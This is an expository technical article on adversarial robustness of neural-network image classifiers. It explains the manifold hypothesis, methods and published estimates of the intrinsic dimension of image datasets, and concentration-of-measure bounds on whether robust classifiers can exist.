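# Low-dimensional data manifolds and sample-efficient robust learning with neural networks

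## The question and the concepts it needs

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to label an input correctly even after someone has altered it slightly to cause an error. A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes it through layers of arithmetic with adjustable parameters, and returns a label. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's labels match those in a collection of examples. Trained networks do well on new photographs, but an attacker can usually find a nearly invisible change that makes them misclassify. Researchers have known this for more than a decade and have not solved it. Some theoretical work attributes the problem to the large number of coordinates in the input, because in the worst case robustness requires networks and training sets that grow exponentially with that number. However, natural data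 seem to occupy only a low-dimensional part of the space of possible inputs, which might greatly reduce the network size and training data needed.

### Adversarial examples, robust error and adversarial training

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale these numbers to lie between 0 and 1, which makes each image a point in a cube with 3,072 axes. The number of axes is the ambient dimension, d.

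An attacker may move this point a little, by at most the perturbation radius, δ. The radius is meaningful only with a stated norm, which is a way of measuring length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, while the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 as the most common choice for CIFAR images. Image files store brightness in levels from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift each of the 3,072 values by up to 8 levels, about 3 per cent of the range. If the attacker shifts every value by the full 8 levels, the ℓ2 length of the change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. At a fixed ℓ∞ radius, this length grows with the square root of d.

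An adversarial example is an altered input, within the radius, that the classifier gets wrong. For a classifier f, and an image x with correct label y drawn at random from the data, the robust error is

P[ some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ has f(x′) ≠ y ],

and robust accuracy is one minus this. Setting δ = 0 gives back the ordinary error. Suppose a network labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and for 500 of those 950 some allowed change produces a wrong label. Its ordinary accuracy is 95 per cent and its robust accuracy 45 per cent. In practice nobody can search the whole set of allowed changes, so experimenters run a battery of strong attacks and count the images that survive. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, the resulting figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where the known ones failed.

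The most widely used defence is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖r‖ ≤ δ of L(θ, x + r, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, r for the perturbation, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner part is an attack called projected gradient descent. Starting from a point near the image, the algorithm computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that is more than δ from its original value, and repeats. The outer part then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered image. Training therefore takes several passes through the network for each update. It directly protects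 only the neighbourhoods of the training images, and this does not guarantee protection for images the network has never seen.

### Why the number of coordinates matters

Points spaced 0.01 apart along a line of length 1 number about 100. A grid with the same spacing in a five-dimensional unit cube has about 100⁵, or ten billion, points. The mathematician Richard Bellman named this growth the curse of dimensionality, according to the textbook chapter *Curses, Blessings, and Surprises in High Dimensions*.

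The covering number of a set at radius η is the smallest number of balls of radius η that together contain it. In the ℓ∞ norm, a ball of radius η is a cube with side 2η and volume (2η)^d. Covering a cube of side 1, which has volume 1, therefore takes at least (1/(2η))^d balls, and a regular grid achieves that number up to rounding. At η = 8/255, the grid has 16 cells along each axis, which makes 4,096 cells in three dimensions and 16^3072, or roughly 10^3699, in 3,072 dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The number of balls also grows exponentially with dimension when they are round. *High-Dimensional Probability* (Vershynin, 2025) shows by a similar comparison of volumes that covering a round ball of radius 1 takes between (1/η)^d and (3/η)^d round balls of radius η, for any η up to 1.

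The count matters for learning because, if nothing else is known about the labels, the right label could change freely from one small cell to the next. A learner would then need an example from nearly every cell, and a network would need enough parameters to store all the labels. Labels of real images are far more orderly, but it remains an open question what kind of order they have and how much it reduces the number of examples and parameters needed.

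### The manifold hypothesis

Locating a point in a room takes three numbers, but locating a point on a bent wire hanging in the room takes only one, the distance along the wire. The wire is a manifold, a set that looks flat when you zoom in far enough on any point. Its intrinsic dimension, k, is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it locally, here 1. Its codimension, d − k, where d is the dimension of the surrounding space, is the number of independent directions that leave it, here 2. A curved sheet of paper in the same room has k = 2 and codimension 1.

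According to the manifold hypothesis, real data of high ambient dimension lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension k. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates this with photographs of faces, which form a small subset of the space of all images. Most points in that space are meaningless noise. One can think of k as the number of ways a picture can vary, such as in pose or lighting, and remain a picture of the same kind. Estimates of k for a single class of CIFAR images are around 20.

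For a flat k-dimensional patch of side 1 lying along the coordinate axes, the covering count falls from (1/2η)^d to (1/2η)^k. With k = 20 and η = 8/255, that is still about 10^24, far more than the number of images in any collection. With η = 1/4 it is 2^20, or about a million, compared with roughly 10^925 for the full cube. Low intrinsic dimension therefore reduces the exponent, but the count is still exponential in k and depends heavily on η, the scale at which the data must be covered.

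A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere, which seems unlikely for images. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, give the example of handwritten digits, where an 8 can surely vary in more ways than a 1. They propose that images lie on a union of manifolds, separate pieces that may differ in dimension, like a wire and a sheet of paper in the same room. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) traces this idea to earlier work on clustering. Classes are natural candidates for the pieces. One can probably morph any handwritten 2 into any other 2 through intermediate 2s, but the path from a 2 to an 8 is likely to pass through shapes that are neither. Formally, the varying dimension is the new part, because several disconnected pieces of equal dimension still count as one manifold.

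The separation between classes, written 2ε, is the smallest distance between two points of different classes. If the perturbation radius δ is smaller than ε, the neighbourhoods that an attacker can reach from two classes never overlap, so every altered image has one correct label. If δ is larger than ε, some altered image may be within reach of both a cat and a dog, and no classifier can label it correctly in both cases. Many authors write ε for the perturbation radius, so the same symbol can mean different things in different papers.

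The other length is the reach, introduced by Herbert Federer. *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* (Aamari, Kim and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the largest number r such that every point less than r from the manifold has a unique nearest point on it. A circle's reach equals its radius, because its centre is the same distance from every point on the circle. A small reach can come from a sharp bend or from a bottleneck, where two stretches that are far apart along the manifold pass close to each other. Some authors use the inverse of the reach, which they call the condition number. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) uses "reach" differently, for the distance from the data to the surface midway between classes, which equals ε.

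### The tube around the data

An attacker can start at any point on the data manifold and move a distance of up to δ in any direction in the d-dimensional space. The points the attacker can reach form the tube, which contains everything within distance δ of the manifold. For the wire in the room, the tube is a sleeve of foam, which is three-dimensional and has volume even though the wire has none. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell stress that the tube always has dimension d, even though the manifold has dimension k. A classifier that is robust at every point of the manifold must be correct on the whole tube.

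This is the central difficulty, and a small calculation shows where it bites. Take the flat patch again, with its ℓ∞ tube of radius δ, and cover the tube with balls of radius η no larger than δ. Apart from rounding and the edges, the number needed is

(1/2η)^k × (δ/η)^(d − k).

At η = δ the second factor is 1, so covering the tube takes no more cubes than covering the patch. At η = δ/2 the second factor is 2^(d − k), which for d = 3,072 and k = 20 is 2^3052. The extra dimensions are therefore harmless if one label applies across the full thickness of the tube and the learner can exploit that, but they make learning infeasible if the learner has to check the interior piece by piece. Flat cubes also make the tube look easier to cover than it is with round ℓ2 balls. If balls of radius δ are centred on the patch, gaps open near the tube's outer surface, since a point at the very edge lies in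 a ball only if the centre is directly beneath it.

When δ is below ε, the right label anywhere in the tube is the label of the nearest data point on the manifold. In that sense the label depends on only k of the d coordinates. But the training images all lie on or near the manifold, so a network learns little from them about the directions that lead off it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that adversarial examples arise naturally from this, because a network's decision boundary can divide the manifold correctly and still pass very close to it.

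### On-manifold and off-manifold perturbations

A change to an image may keep it on the data manifold or take it off. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, illustrate the difference with handwritten digits. The corners of these images are always blank, so an attacker who adds a faint speckle there makes an off-manifold change. Thickening a digit's stroke or shortening its tail gives another plausible digit, so it is an on-manifold change. A small perturbation in a random direction is almost entirely off-manifold. If the manifold has dimension k and the input space has dimension d, on average only a fraction k/d of the perturbation's squared length lies along the manifold, which is under 1 per cent for k = 20 and d = 3,072.

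A large enough on-manifold change can turn a 5 into a real 6, so Stutz and colleagues count an on-manifold change as an adversarial example only if the original label remains the most probable one under the true data distribution. They measure the size of the change in the coordinates of the manifold (thickness, slant and so on) rather than in pixel values, so their on-manifold radius is not comparable with 8/255.

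A definition of robust error must specify which changes to an image count. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, use two definitions. The general one allows every x′ within δ of the image, while the one for data on a manifold allows only those x′ that also lie on the manifold. A classifier with zero error under the second definition may be wrong at almost every point within δ of the manifold, so a theorem about that error does not guarantee robustness against an attacker who can leave the manifold.

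### Size, samples and smoothness

The size of a network, W, is its number of parameters. Sample complexity, N, is the number of training examples needed to reach a given error. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, define it precisely for robust learning. In their definition, N examples suffice if a single algorithm, for every distribution under consideration, has probability at least 2/3 of producing a classifier within the target robust error. The 2/3 is arbitrary, and moderately more data can bring the probability as close to 1 as desired.

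The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, because a line can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no arrangement of four points allows all sixteen. For the usual kinds of network, the VC dimension grows at most polynomially with W. So if a task requires a family of networks to produce every labelling of exponentially many points, W must be exponential too.

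The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit change of input. Suppose a network gives a positive score for one class and a negative score for the other. If the score at an image is m and the Lipschitz constant is Λ, no perturbation shorter than m/Λ can change the predicted class. A score that must fall from 1 to −1 across a gap of 2ε needs a constant of at least 1/ε, so classes that are closer together require a steeper function.

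### Four questions about robustness

Robust learning raises four questions: whether a robust classifier exists, whether a network of modest size can represent one, whether a modest number of examples suffices to learn it, and whether ordinary training finds it. Bubeck and colleagues listed similar possible reasons why known classifiers are not robust: no robust classifier exists, learning one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm. Their list leaves out network size, and its last two entries both concern training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, also notes that robustness may fail for several reasons, and describes it as a further layer on the field's usual concerns of approximation, generalisation and optimisation.

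Whether a robust classifier exists depends only on the data and the radius, not on the network. Measurements of the separation between classes bear directly on this question, as do theorems on how widely a distribution spreads through space. Knowing that such a classifier exists may be of little practical use. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) acknowledges this limitation of its own existence theorem, which in general gives no method for constructing the classifier and so does not affect results on computational hardness.

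The question of how large a network must be is mostly addressed by theorems. One can prove that a modest W suffices by constructing a network and counting its parameters. Lower bounds on W typically come from counting labellings and using the VC dimension. The known bounds for robust classification are exponential in d for general data and exponential in k for the on-manifold version of the problem. Experiments are weaker evidence here because, when a trained network fails, a network of the same size with better parameters might still succeed.

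Learning theory gives bounds on the number of examples, N, often by assuming a learner with unlimited computing time, and experiments can vary N while holding the network fixed. Training is also subject to the limits of real algorithms. Evidence about training comes from attacks on trained networks, using both artificial data whose manifold is known and photographs, and from proofs that whole classes of algorithms need exponential time on certain tasks.

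If a network of modest size, trained on a modest number of examples, provably withstood every perturbation of radius δ on nearly all images, that would settle all four questions for that kind of data and that radius. If a network reaches a robust accuracy of only 60 per cent, the questions remain open, because the score alone doesn't show whether the network is too small, had too few examples or was badly trained, or whether the classes overlap at that radius.

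## Measurements of the dimension of natural data

Replacing d by k in an exponent helps only if k is small for real data, and researchers have to estimate k from the distances between images. They mostly agree that k is well below the number of pixels, but their estimates vary widely. For images of a handwritten 1, which have 784 pixels, estimates range from about 8 to about 85.

### How to estimate a dimension

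The common methods find each image's nearest neighbours in the collection by straight-line distance and measure how those neighbours spread out. The most direct is local principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the neighbours vary most and measures the variance along each. A smooth k-dimensional manifold in d-dimensional space is almost flat near any point, so the neighbours should vary along k directions and hardly at all along the other d − k. If they evenly fill a flat k-dimensional ball of radius R, the variance is R²/(k + 2) along each of the k directions and zero along the rest.

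In real data the small variances are never exactly zero, so the analyst needs a cut-off. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) gives the usual rule, which is to count the directions whose variance exceeds 5 per cent of the largest. Variances of 0.21, 0.19, 0.008 and 0.001 would give a dimension of 2. The estimate is the average of these counts over all the images. The analysis has to be local because curvature distorts the result at larger scales. The points of a whole circle, for example, vary equally in two directions, so a global analysis would give a dimension of 2 instead of 1.

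The maximum likelihood estimator, which Levina and Bickel proposed in 2004, uses only distances. If points evenly fill a k-dimensional ball of radius R, the share of them within distance r of the centre is (r/R)^k. It follows that log(R/r), averaged over the points, equals 1/k. Write T_j for the distance from an image x to its j-th nearest neighbour, and suppose the analyst uses m neighbours. The estimate at x is then

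k̂(x) = 1 / [ average of log(T_m / T_j) over j = 1, …, m − 1 ].

Suppose an image's three nearest neighbours lie at distances 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4. The two logarithms are log(2.4/2.0) = 0.182 and log(2.4/2.2) = 0.087. Their average is 0.135, so the estimated dimension is 1/0.135, or about 7.4. To estimate one dimension for a whole collection, most later work computes this average logarithm for each image, averages the results over all images, and then inverts.

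The two-nearest-neighbour estimator (TwoNN) keeps the neighbourhood as small as possible. For each image it needs only the ratio μ = T₂/T₁, the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first. Given the second neighbour's distance, the first is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of that radius, so the chance that μ exceeds a number t is t^(−k). If F(μ) is the share of images whose ratio is at most μ, then

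−log(1 − F(μ)) = k × log μ,

and a plot of the left side against log μ is a straight line through the origin with slope k. Take five images with ratios 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.2 and 4.0. The values of F are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The left side is 0.22, 0.51, 0.92 and 1.61 for the first four, and infinite for the fifth, which drops out. The values of log μ are 0.10, 0.26, 0.47 and 0.79. The best-fitting line has slope 2.0, so the estimated dimension is 2.

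The measurement becomes more sensitive to small errors in distance as the dimension k increases. By the same formula, half of all ratios should exceed 2^(1/k), which is 1.41 for k = 2, 1.035 for k = 20 and 1.023 for k = 30. A change of about 1 per cent in the ratios therefore separates a dimension of 20 from one of 30. All three methods also assume that the neighbourhood is flat, evenly filled and free of noise.

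### Estimates for standard image collections

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applied the maximum likelihood estimator to seven image datasets, and its estimates became the standard reference. The datasets include MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), CelebA (faces), MS-COCO (everyday scenes) and ImageNet, whose photographs each have 150,528 values at the usual size.

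| Collection | 3 neighbours | 5 neighbours | 10 neighbours | 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CelebA | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

Every estimate is far smaller than the number of pixels. Changing m alone can double an estimate, but it barely affects the ranking of the datasets, except that CelebA moves from below CIFAR-100 to above it. The choice of estimator matters more. On CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues got 21 from maximum likelihood with five neighbours, 11 from TwoNN, 7 from a method based on paths between neighbours, and 96 from a variant of maximum likelihood that tries to correct for curvature.

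They preferred maximum likelihood because it did best on images whose dimension they could control. They generated these images with BigGAN, a network trained to turn 128 random numbers into a realistic photograph, by holding most of the numbers at zero and letting the rest vary. The network cannot raise dimension, so the images have at most as many dimensions as there are free numbers. With ten free numbers and pictures of basenji dogs, the maximum likelihood estimates settled near 10, while those from the other methods were far off. For some other subjects, such as coffee, the estimates stayed below 10, possibly because the network does not use all ten numbers to vary the picture.

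The test also exposes a ceiling. The following estimates come from 10,000 basenji images each.

| Free numbers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate, 5 neighbours | 1.7 | 4.1 | 9.3 | 15.7 | 23.5 | 28.7 | 28.5 |
| Estimate, 20 neighbours | 2.2 | 5.5 | 11.8 | 19.0 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 31.3 |

The estimate barely changes beyond 32 free numbers. This may be partly due to the generator, since the number of free inputs is only an upper bound on the dimension. In another experiment without this weakness, Pope and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images along 256 fixed directions, which guarantees a dimension of at least 256. The estimate with five neighbours rose only from 21 to 28. With 2,560 noise directions, it reached 197. So a collection with a dimension in the hundreds can produce an estimate in the twenties, and the estimates for the unaltered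 collections do not rule out dimensions that high.

Most of the shortfall probably comes from having too few images. In k dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/k), where N is the number of images, so halving it takes 2^k times as many images. For k = 20, that is about a million times as many. In any realistic collection, even the nearest neighbours are far away, and the neighbourhood is neither flat nor evenly filled. Pope and colleagues add that the figures in the noise experiment may also be low because differences between the pictures themselves still dominate the distances.

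### Dimension and the number of examples for ordinary learning

Pope and colleagues also tested whether dimension predicts how many examples a network needs. They generated images of basenjis and beagles using 16, 32, 64 or 128 free numbers, shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels, and trained a standard network to tell the breeds apart. At higher dimensions, the network needed more training images to reach the same test error. They then fixed the free numbers at 128 and varied the width of the images from 16 to 256 pixels, which made almost no difference to the number of training images needed.

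Real images showed a similar but looser pattern. The researchers drew pairs of classes from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at a common size, and the datasets with higher estimated dimensions generally needed more examples. Some curves crossed when there were few examples, and the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 was smaller than their estimated dimensions suggested.

These experiments support the idea that k matters more than d for ordinary accuracy, but they provide little evidence about robust accuracy because they didn't include adversarial attacks. The larger images came from copying pixels, so the extra coordinates held no new information. An attacker, however, can change each copy separately.

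### Classes with different dimensions

A single dimension estimate for a dataset hides differences between its parts. The union of manifolds hypothesis of Brown and colleagues allows for such differences, and they tested it in two steps. They first tested whether classes lie on separate pieces. Many image generators, including BigGAN, pass random numbers through a continuous function. A continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set, so if the data lie on separate pieces, a single generator must produce some images that lie between them. Using a separate generator for each class avoids this problem.

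Brown and colleagues trained both arrangements with the same amount of computation and scored how realistic the generated images were, with lower scores being better. Using a separate generator for each class improved the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. To check that the extra parameters were not the cause, they split the images at random instead of by class, and the scores got worse on both datasets. On SVHN, however, the random split did slightly better than the split by class, and on CIFAR-100 separate generators did much worse, which they attribute to the small number of images per class. Even the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results cannot establish that the classes are strictly separate, because the scores would presumably be much the same if rare images connected two classes. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that some classes, such as 1s and 7s, may be connected.

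In the second step, they applied the maximum likelihood estimator to each class separately. The estimates varied widely between classes in every dataset except SVHN, and repeated calculations on random subsets indicated that this spread was not due to chance. On CIFAR-100, classes with higher estimates tended to be harder to classify, but the correlation with accuracy was only about −0.27, so dimension accounts for roughly 7 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

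Mixing classes of different dimension also biases the estimate for a whole dataset. Brown and colleagues combined equal numbers of two kinds of generated image, whose separate estimates were 22 and 3, and the estimate for the mixture was 5. The estimator averages 1/k, which favours the smaller value. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* points out that the dimension of a union is that of its highest-dimensional piece. If the number of samples needed for learning grows exponentially with dimension, that piece also accounts for most of the samples needed, and a pooled estimate will understate how many are required.

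### Estimates from diffusion models

A diffusion model can be used to estimate k despite the shortage of images. It is a network trained to remove noise from images, and its output at a noisy image, called the score, points towards cleaner images. If clean images lie on a manifold, scores near it should point towards it at right angles to its surface. One can therefore make many noisy copies of an image, collect their scores, and count the independent directions they span to estimate the codimension. Subtracting this from d gives an estimate of k.

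In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) applied this method from Stanczuk and colleagues to three collections of 784-pixel images. For MNIST, the estimates ranged from 66 for the digit 1 to 120 for the digit 2. They ranged from 128 to 205 for KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters, and from 125 to 596 for Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothing. The lowest MNIST estimate is five times the highest MNIST estimate in the table from Pope and colleagues.

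Diffusion models can generate as many samples near a picture as needed, so the dimension estimates need not rely on distant neighbours. But these estimates describe the manifold that the model has learned, which may differ from that of the data. The analyst must also decide which directions are too weak to count, much as in PCA.

The two estimates give very different covering counts. At η = 1/4, covering a flat patch takes 2^k cubes, which is about 8,000 for k = 13 and about 10^36 for k = 120. A bound that is exponential in k could therefore be acceptable under the first estimate and too large to be useful under the second. The codimension changes much less, from 771 for k = 13 to 664 for k = 120, so an attacker has hundreds of off-manifold directions under either estimate. For the item of clothing with k = 596, the codimension is 188.

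### Why the estimators disagree

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux compared eight estimators on the same data. For the 6,742 images of the digit 1 in MNIST, five methods estimated a dimension between 7.9 and 10.0, including maximum likelihood at 9.0. TwoNN gave 13.0, local PCA 15.4, and a version of local PCA that corrects for curvature 84.7. The agreement among the lower figures is limited evidence that they are right, because most of those methods use distances to near neighbours and so share the same biases. The range of 8 to 11 that researchers commonly expect for this digit is itself based on earlier estimates.

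Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux also tested the methods on 698 pictures of a sculpted face. The pictures differ only in the position of the camera (two numbers) and the lighting (one number), so k is plausibly 3. TwoNN gave 3.5 and maximum likelihood 4.3, but local PCA gave 10.1 and its curvature-corrected version 25.7, even though the corrected version had been among the most accurate methods on artificial manifolds. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux suspect that real pictures vary slightly in a great many directions, and that these small variances add up and inflate the PCA estimates.

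On artificial manifolds, by contrast, the distance-based methods underestimate high dimensions. With 500 points on a 20-dimensional sphere, maximum likelihood gave 13.5 and TwoNN 15.9. Uneven sampling made the underestimates worse. In theory, the best possible estimator's chance of error on well-behaved manifolds falls exponentially with the sample size. However, this result assumes that the points lie exactly on the manifold, and the sample sizes it requires in high dimensions may be impractical.

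The accuracy of an estimate also depends on the manifold's shape. In *HomID*, Das, Iosue and Albert (2026) tested six estimators on mathematical spaces that bend differently in different directions and whose dimension is given by a formula. The average error was about 12 per cent for TwoNN and for local PCA, 19 per cent for maximum likelihood and 75 per cent for a method from the study of fractals. Another method overestimated the dimension of one family of spaces more than sixfold. On all but one family, the estimators generally did worse than on spheres of the same dimension, which developers usually use to test them. Das and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the uneven bending causes the errors. They write that estimators may disagree on real data because the estimators are biased or because the manifold hypothesis is false.

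### Noise and scale

Too few examples usually lower an estimate, and noise raises it. Rueff, Ghezal and colleagues (2026) show the effect of noise unusually clearly in *3L-D*, a paper from a company that makes low-light imaging equipment. They filmed the same scale models in bright light and at five levels of simulated night, using a mechanism that repeated every movement precisely, so the scene was identical at each level. The estimated dimension was about 2 to 3 in bright light, 7 under a simulated cloudy full moon, 20 under a crescent moon, and between 31 and 36 in near-darkness, where the pictures had lost most of their content.

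Noise has this effect because it moves each picture in every direction independently, so the data fill the whole space at distances much smaller than the noise. Choi (2026), in *Manifold Hypothesis*, proves that the local PCA estimate tends to the full ambient dimension d if the amount of noise stays fixed while the number of data points grows and the neighbourhoods shrink. Choi also proves that averaging repeated measurements of each point can recover the true dimension if the number of repeats grows fast enough, but ordinary photographs do not come with repeated measurements.

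Larger neighbourhoods average out the noise, but the manifold may bend too much within them to look flat. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux call this the noise–curvature dilemma. They found that dimension estimates rise faster with noise on strongly curved manifolds, and that more data does not help. Some researchers have responded by replacing the idea of one true dimension with an effective dimension, which is how many numbers describe the data at a chosen scale.

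For robustness, the relevant scales include the perturbation radius δ. A nearest-neighbour estimate measures dimension at the scale of the distance between neighbouring images in the dataset, which may be much larger than δ. At the scale of δ, the dimension could be higher, because of noise and fine detail, or lower, if the estimator's neighbours lay on different branches of the manifold.

### Representations inside networks and language data

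Researchers have also applied these estimators to the activation vectors that inputs produce at each layer of a network. Most such studies report that the dimension rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* shows that the rise cannot be real, because almost every layer in common use has a finite Lipschitz constant, and such a function cannot increase the dimension of its input data. The result also covers unions of manifolds. The estimators get even the direction of change wrong here, which contradicts the usual defence that biased estimators still rank dimensions correctly.

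The paper attributes the rise to the early layers of language models, where the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios towards one. For example, if the first and second neighbours lie at distances 1.0 and 1.1 and a layer adds 1.0 to both, the ratio falls from 1.10 to 1.05. If those were the median ratios, the TwoNN estimate would rise from about 7 to about 14, although the true dimension had not increased. The estimates closely followed a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over the available directions. They may therefore capture a real property of the data other than the dimension of a manifold. The proof is about layers of a network and does not show that the estimates for raw pixels are wrong, but those estimates come from the same formulas.

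Language data pose a more basic problem. A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a fixed list of numbers called an embedding. The vocabulary is finite, so the embeddings form a finite set of points, which has dimension zero. The same paper extends the argument to the model's hidden layers, where finite sequences of tokens can produce only a countable set of points. It also notes that Robinson and colleagues (2025) have raised other objections to describing token embeddings as a manifold. A positive estimate for text therefore cannot be the dimension of the data in the strict sense, though it may still usefully summarize how the points are arranged at a larger scale. The argument is specific to tokens and does not apply to images.

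### What a low dimension leaves open

Even if an estimate of 20 were exactly right, the data might not lie on a smooth manifold. The distance-based methods also return a number for fractals, which have a dimension but are rough at every scale. Choi gives the example of chaotic physical systems, whose long-run states may form a fractal of low dimension.

A low dimension also does not limit the volume of the manifold. The count of (1/2η)^k cubes was for a patch of side 1, and a manifold with a thousand times the volume needs roughly a thousand times as many. Kiani and colleagues describe a smooth curve, with k = 1, that winds through an exponentially large number of the corner regions of a high-dimensional cube. The number of balls needed to cover this curve grows exponentially with a power of d. The reach is also unknown, because the way neighbours spread around one image does not show whether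 another stretch of the manifold passes close by. The separation between classes needs its own measurements.

In 2016, Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan showed how to test whether data lie near a manifold whose dimension, volume and reach are within stated limits. According to Kiani and colleagues, the number of samples required grows exponentially with the dimension. Choi's method uses repeated noisy measurements of each point. It either produces a specific smooth manifold, with a guaranteed minimum reach and maximum distance from the true set of possible data, or returns no verdict. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability, but only if no part of the true set is too rare to sample. The user must know independently that this condition is met.

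Even a successful certificate of this kind does not show that the data lie on a manifold. Choi's first example is a circle of radius 1 with a short straight branch attached, which is not a manifold because it does not look like a line where the branch joins. If the branch has length 0.001, a random sample of 1,000 points misses it about 85 per cent of the time, and measuring those points more precisely would not reveal it. The second example is a thin ring with a circle running through its middle. Every point of the ring is close to the circle, but the ring is two-dimensional and the circle is one-dimensional.

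The ring is the tube around the circle, and photographs with a little independent noise in every pixel are similar. They can lie close to a low-dimensional manifold while filling a full-dimensional region around it. A theorem that assumes the data lie exactly on a manifold therefore applies to them only approximately, and noise uses up part of the distance between the manifold and the edge of the tube before an attacker makes any change.

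## Whether a robust classifier exists for concentrated data

Some theorems show that every classifier must have adversarial examples on certain high-dimensional data, while others show that a robust classifier exists for other data. These results are consistent because the theorems make different assumptions about how the data are distributed in the input space.

### Concentration of measure

On a globe of radius 1, the points within a distance of 0.1 of the northern hemisphere, measured along the surface, make up about 55 per cent of the area. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the same neighbourhood of a hemisphere covers all but at most one part in seven million of the area. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. It holds for every set that covers at least half of the sphere because, by an isoperimetric inequality, a hemisphere has the smallest neighbourhood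 of all such sets.

Much smaller sets also have large neighbourhoods. Suppose each input is a list of 3,072 independent standard normal numbers, with a typical length of about 55, and a classifier gets 1 per cent of inputs wrong. By the Gaussian version of the inequality, at least 99.6 per cent of inputs then lie within a distance of 5 of a misclassified input.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues state the argument for any data distribution in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). Let h(α, δ) be the smallest share of the data that can lie within δ of a set holding a share α. A classifier with ordinary error α then has robust error of at least h(α, δ), if each altered input is judged by its own true label. This bound is more damaging the faster h grows with δ, which depends on the data. They estimated h for image collections, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, by searching for sets whose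 neighbourhoods stay small. In most settings, the estimated limit on robustness was far above what the best robustly trained networks of the time achieved, so concentration of measure could not be the only reason for their failures. The search shows only that a suitable set of errors could exist, and a learning algorithm might be unable to find a classifier with those errors.

### The bound and its density term

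Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a bound that applies even to classifiers with no ordinary errors. On the sphere, take a class c whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the surface. The other labels cover at least half, so all but a share √(π/8) × exp(−(d − 1)δ²/2) of the sphere lies within δ of a point with another label. Only images in that remaining share can be safe. Let V_c be the peak density of class c, as a multiple of the density of evenly spread data. The class can then have at most V_c times that share of its images in the safe region. With probability at least

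1 − V_c × √(π/8) × exp(−(d − 1)δ²/2),

the classifier gets a random image of class c wrong, either as it stands or after some change of at most δ.

The exponential term shrinks quickly as d grows, but V_c may grow just as quickly. For evenly spread data, V_c is 1, and at d = 3,072 and δ = 0.1 almost every image is vulnerable. If the class occupies only one ten-millionth of the sphere, V_c is at least ten million, and the bound falls below zero and gives no information.

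For images, which lie in a cube, the corresponding ℓ2 bound is

1 − U_c × exp(−πδ²) / (2πδ),

where U_c is the peak density of the class in the cube. (The original theorem has 2π in the exponent, but Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, point out that its proof gives π.) At δ = 1.74, the ℓ2 length of a full 8-level shift of a CIFAR image, the bound is above zero only if U_c is below about 146,000. Restricting just 18 of the 3,072 pixel values to half their range already raises the density to 2^18, or about 262,000.

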